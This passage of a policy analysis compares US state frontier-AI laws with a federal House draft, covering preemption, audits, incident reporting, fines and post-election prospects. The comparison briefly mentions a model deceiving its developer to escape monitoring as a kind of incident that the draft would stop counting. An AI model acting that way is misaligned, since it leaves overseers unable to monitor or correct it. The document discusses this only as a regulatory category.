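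A more serious worry is that copying could lock states into a modest template. CSIS observes that state bills lose their most controversial provisions as legislators learn from one another, and suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". New York and Massachusetts quickly moved toward that version. The template is modest because it largely reflects what companies were already doing, and CSIS cites outside reviewers who rate that practice poorly. The Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI scored companies' risk management, and the highest score was 34%.

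The template's computing threshold is also aging. It comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and more efficient training methods could put dangerous capabilities in models below it. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that focusing on the largest models could create a false sense of security. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. An early version of SB 53 included a slower process, in which the attorney general would have reported such a danger to the legislature with a proposal, but the final law dropped it.

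So far, definitions seem to change less than duties do as states copy from one another. California, New York and Illinois all kept the 10^26 figure, but they differed on outside audits. California's SB 53 gained an audit requirement in July 2025 and lost it before passage. New York's bill began with one, but the final law left it out. Illinois later adopted one. Michigan's bill also has one, although it would let a developer decide whether and how to report incidents.

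Critics also doubt that state officials can judge frontier models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is better equipped to do so. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, and none of the state laws gives a regulator such access. But those agreements are voluntary, and the center is small, with a current appropriation of $15 million according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a document on the House draft. States can rely less on their own officials' judgment by making developers pay for expert auditors, as Illinois does, though someone still has to be able to recognize a bad audit.

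Only states with Democratic governors have enacted frontier laws. This limits the laws' reach less than it would for most policies, because a Texan can read a framework published under California law. It does make the laws more vulnerable in Washington when Republicans hold power there, though the fight over preemption doesn't follow party lines. *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, a blog post by Whittaker for the think tank Third Way, calls preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology, since Republican states are writing their own tech rules and their governors are defending them. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reports.

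### Who should write the rules

Supporters of state action argue that waiting for Congress means having no rules. In his SB 1047 veto message, which Kohler quotes, Newsom defended a state role even in national security: "A California-only approach may well be warranted—especially absent federal action by Congress." In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the House draft would turn a floor into a ceiling, so that states could no longer require more than the federal minimum. He argues that states have been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled.

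Advocates of a single federal standard disagree about how strict it should be. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 calls for light regulation and for preempting burdensome state laws. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and a sponsor of the House draft, wants audits and penalties. Her office says standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". States would help enforce them, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supports the effort but objects to an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets.

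Others think disclosure requirements are too weak, whether state or federal. CSIS uses the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic restricted it to vetted organizations in April 2026, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that choice and that another company might have released the model. CSIS sees a growing case for a legal duty to hold back dangerous models, though it also praises the states' disclosure laws as a sound base for federal policy. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the House draft didn't do enough about the dangers of advanced AI to justify preempting the states.

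The last two camps overlap more than they appear to in the argument over preemption. Trahan's audit would be stricter than anything in SB 53, and someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk could reasonably accept federal preemption in exchange for it. The trade looks worse to someone who expects a future administration to neglect the audits.

### Preemption from the moratorium to the House draft

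In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz led an attempt to add a moratorium on state AI laws to that year's budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its backers cut the proposed pause from ten years to five before the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposes preemption, attributes the defeat to vague drafting that made the moratorium broader than Cruz's team had publicly claimed, and to the awkward workarounds needed to fit Senate budget rules. If that is right, senators were partly objecting to how this moratorium was written, and a narrower one could win more votes.

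President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and that the Federal Communications Commission check whether those rules interfered with its work. The executive order of December 2025 assigned a new litigation task force to challenge state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the statute violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law.

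The main court fight so far concerns Colorado, and *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 explainer from Addicting Info, treats the state as the test case. The fight began over Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which has since been repealed, so it is little evidence of how a frontier law would fare. SB 53 has stayed in force throughout 2026.

The March 2026 framework asked Congress for a statute that would displace existing and future state AI laws, which the earlier order couldn't do. Within weeks, Mythos had complicated the administration's position. The White House considered reviewing the most capable models before release, and its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing them only after they had been "proven safe". The order Trump signed in June made the reviews voluntary.

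Days later, on June 4, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft would not block general laws, common-law claims such as product liability, or rules on the use of AI.

That line is hard to draw. In the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a chatbot law, a rule on how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive, but a rule that requires the company to train or test the model differently might not. The clause would most clearly apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. Trahan's office describes those three as "federalized" and reserves "preempted" for laws such as AB 2013, but Roll Call notes that the bill makes no such distinction. Under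 either label, the states couldn't enforce their own versions.

The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### What the House draft took from SB 53

The federal draft clearly borrows from state text, though it changes the duties more than the vocabulary. It uses California's terms "frontier AI framework", "large frontier developer" and "critical safety incident", and defines catastrophic risk with California's phrase "a foreseeable and material risk". The 10^26 threshold went from Biden's order to the states and then into the federal draft.

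| Subject | SB 53 | House draft, June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest developers covered | No minimum revenue | More than $50 million in revenue | Narrower |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Same figures, with no single-incident condition | Broader |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | Same | None |
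| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Same | None |
| Critical safety incident | Usually requires actual harm; covers some deception by a model | Requires no actual harm; omits deception | Mixed |
| Outside audit | None | Every six months, by a licensed organization | Stricter |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of rights; anonymous internal channel | No retaliation; double back pay for victims | Mixed |
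| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | Unclear |

The audit is the biggest addition. Under the draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations". Each large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment to judge whether the company's framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it. This goes beyond all three state laws, since an Illinois auditor has little basis for objecting to a weak framework. CAISI could also order an extra audit after a serious incident and revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence. The requirement scores four on the test for an operative requirement. Its strength would still depend on what counts as an "acceptable" level of risk reduction, and the draft would let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum standards and update key definitions.

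The federal draft omits New York's and Illinois's registration systems and would extend their deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. California's SB 53 would require a startup with $40 million in revenue to publish a transparency report if it trained a frontier model. The federal draft would exempt the startup and stop California from requiring the report.

The new definition of an incident would drop the requirement of actual harm, so it might cover events like the Hugging Face attack, which California officials thought SB 53 didn't cover. But a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring would no longer count as an incident on that ground alone.

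The draft's fines could be heavier or lighter than those in state law, depending on how courts count violations. A developer that went 90 days without a framework could owe up to $90 million under the draft, but only $1 million in California if a court treated the whole period as one violation. The Future of Privacy Forum still thinks the draft may be more lenient, because the state laws have no clear daily cap and a state might pursue several violations from the same day.

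State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules and choose to receive the incident reports and audits. This would give a small state evidence that it could not get by copying SB 53. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* adds that auditors could refer violations directly to attorneys general who opted in.

### After the November 2026 elections

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer,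 but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass within months. He expects it to set demanding safety rules, require the most powerful models to pass tests and win approval, and displace fewer state laws. Part of his reasoning is that with 56 Senate seats, which then looked possible, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

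Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can still veto any federal bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Even with 56 senators and 261 House seats, the upper end of what Hashim gave, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim guesses that Trump might sign a bill he would have rejected a year ago, because the election embarrassed Trump's advisers and AI companies are softening their opposition. Hashim admits this is uncertain.

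In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, an analysis for Lawfare, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election even if a federal standard follows.

The wording of any preemption clause will determine what happens to the strongest duty in state law, Illinois's audit requirement. The first Illinois audits are due to start in January 2028. If Congress passed the June draft unchanged in early 2027, the draft would suspend them until early 2030, and federal audits would begin at about the time the Illinois ones were supposed to. The preemption and CAISI's authority would both expire after three years. Developers would then face the state laws again, including any that legislators had failed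 to update in the meantime.
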